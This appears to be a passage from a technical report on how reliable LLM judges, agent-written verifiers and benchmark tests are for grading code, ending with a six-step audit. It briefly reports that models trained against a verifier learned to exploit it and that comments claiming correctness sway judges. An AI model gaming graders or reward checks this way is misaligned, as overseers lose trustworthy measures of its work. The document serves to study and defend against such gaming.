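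These figures measure the work after revision, so they don't show how often the reviewer's verdicts were right. They are still relevant to whether to hide the coding model's account of its work. On Terminal-Bench, gains were larger when reviewers saw the full record of the session (8.4 and 9.5 points) than when they didn't (5.9 and 6.9). On SWE-bench Verified, there was no consistent difference. A reviewer that can run checks may be able to test the claims in the record.

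#### Verifiers that agents write

An agent can also write a program that does the judging. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave 19 models 222 tasks and asked for a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. They ran these verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. The main score is

share of valid solutions accepted + share of invalid solutions rejected − 100,

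so a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 |

Every model was better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. On the 47 code tasks, the verifiers accepted only 40% of valid solutions on average. More reasoning barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

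Where the researchers had detailed records, about 90% or more of the wrongful rejections came from verifiers that rejected everything. Many of the verifiers they inspected enforced a rule that the task did not contain. For one bug in the web framework Django, the agent tested its verifier on a fix to `query.py`, which the verifier accepted. But the verifier rejected valid fixes that changed an `__init__.py` file, and the agent's own tests included no such fix. Some of the repository-specific rubrics that Raghavendra and colleagues studied had the same fault.

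Comments claiming that a program is correct have no effect on a verifier that only runs the program. But a generated verifier can be too rigid, accepting only one way of solving the task. In reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average, a verifier that rejects every attempt gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the task. This wastes effort but does less harm than rewarding empty answers.

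#### Faults in the tests

Tests that people write have faults too. Before their 2025 study, Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Java and 230 Python problems. The reference solution failed its own tests in 20 Java and 39 Python problems. An empty function passed the tests in nine of the remaining Java problems. A function that only returned a fixed value, such as `null` or 0, passed in another 17 Java problems and one Python problem. The researchers had to discard 20% of the Java problems and 17% of the Python ones.

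Popular benchmarks for coding agents more often have the opposite fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 (16%), had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests enforced implementation details and others checked for functions not named in the task, according to The Decoder, which mistakenly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark.

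OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

If a test rejects a correct patch and the judge accepts it, the comparison counts the judge's right answer as an error. The number of these false errors can also differ between the models that write the patches, because a test that requires certain names or a certain structure will reject some coding styles more often than others.

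### Reading less into the scores

Faros AI left its judge's style bias in place and changed how it used the scores. It treats differences below about 0.07 as ties. When it needs a finer comparison, it runs each model on a sample of tasks that have real tests, estimates how much the judge overrates that model, and adjusts the model's average. For example, if model A averages 0.82 and model B 0.79, but the judge overrates A by 0.06 more than B on the tested tasks, B leads by 0.03 after the correction.

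Faros tested this correction on held-out tasks and found that it recovered most of the ranking accuracy lost to style. The correction works only if the bias is stable across sets of tasks.

Comparing the bias of two models also takes more tasks than it may seem to. Faros describes its sample only as small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the estimated difference in bias has a standard error of 0.25 × √(2/n) for n tasks per model. With 50 tasks per model, that is 0.05, which is too large to tell whether a gap of 0.03 is real. Reducing it to 0.02 takes a little over 300 tasks per model. Using the same tasks for both models helps, because some of the variation then cancels out.

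Faulty tests can also limit the correction. Faros measured the bias on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, and counted patches that passed none of the tests as complete failures. Some of those patches may have been correct solutions that a faulty test rejected. In those cases, the preference for a particular style would come from the test, and adjusting the judge's scores would make them less accurate.

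### An audit that a team can run

A team that already has a judge could check it in six steps.

1. Collect correct and faulty programs like those the judge will grade, ideally at least 200 of each. For every task, confirm that the tests pass two different correct solutions and fail an empty one. CoderEval's tests often failed one of these checks, and the generated verifiers often rejected the second solution.
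2. Judge the unedited programs several times, and show any pairs in both orders. This measures noise and position bias. In the study of safety judges by Weng and colleagues, noise explained most of GPT-5.4-mini's apparent sensitivity to rewording.
3. Edit the programs with a claim of correctness, a false description, new names and unused code, and run them to confirm that they still behave the same. Report acceptance separately for correct and faulty programs, since Moon and colleagues' comment "correct code" hardly changed GPT-4o's average accuracy while raising both acceptance rates.
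4. Group the patches that pass no tests by the model that wrote them, and compare the judge's average scores. Faros needed about ten minutes per benchmark for this. Read some of the highest-scoring patches, in case the tests are wrong.
5. Apply one remedy at a time and repeat the second and third steps. Keep it only if the judge still separates correct from faulty programs about as well as before, which the tests-first prompt did not.
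6. Decide how large a difference in scores has to be before it counts, and repeat the audit whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes. If the scores will serve as rewards, also inspect highly rewarded answers during training. General-verifier resisted nearly all of the known misleading texts, yet every model trained against it learned to exploit it.
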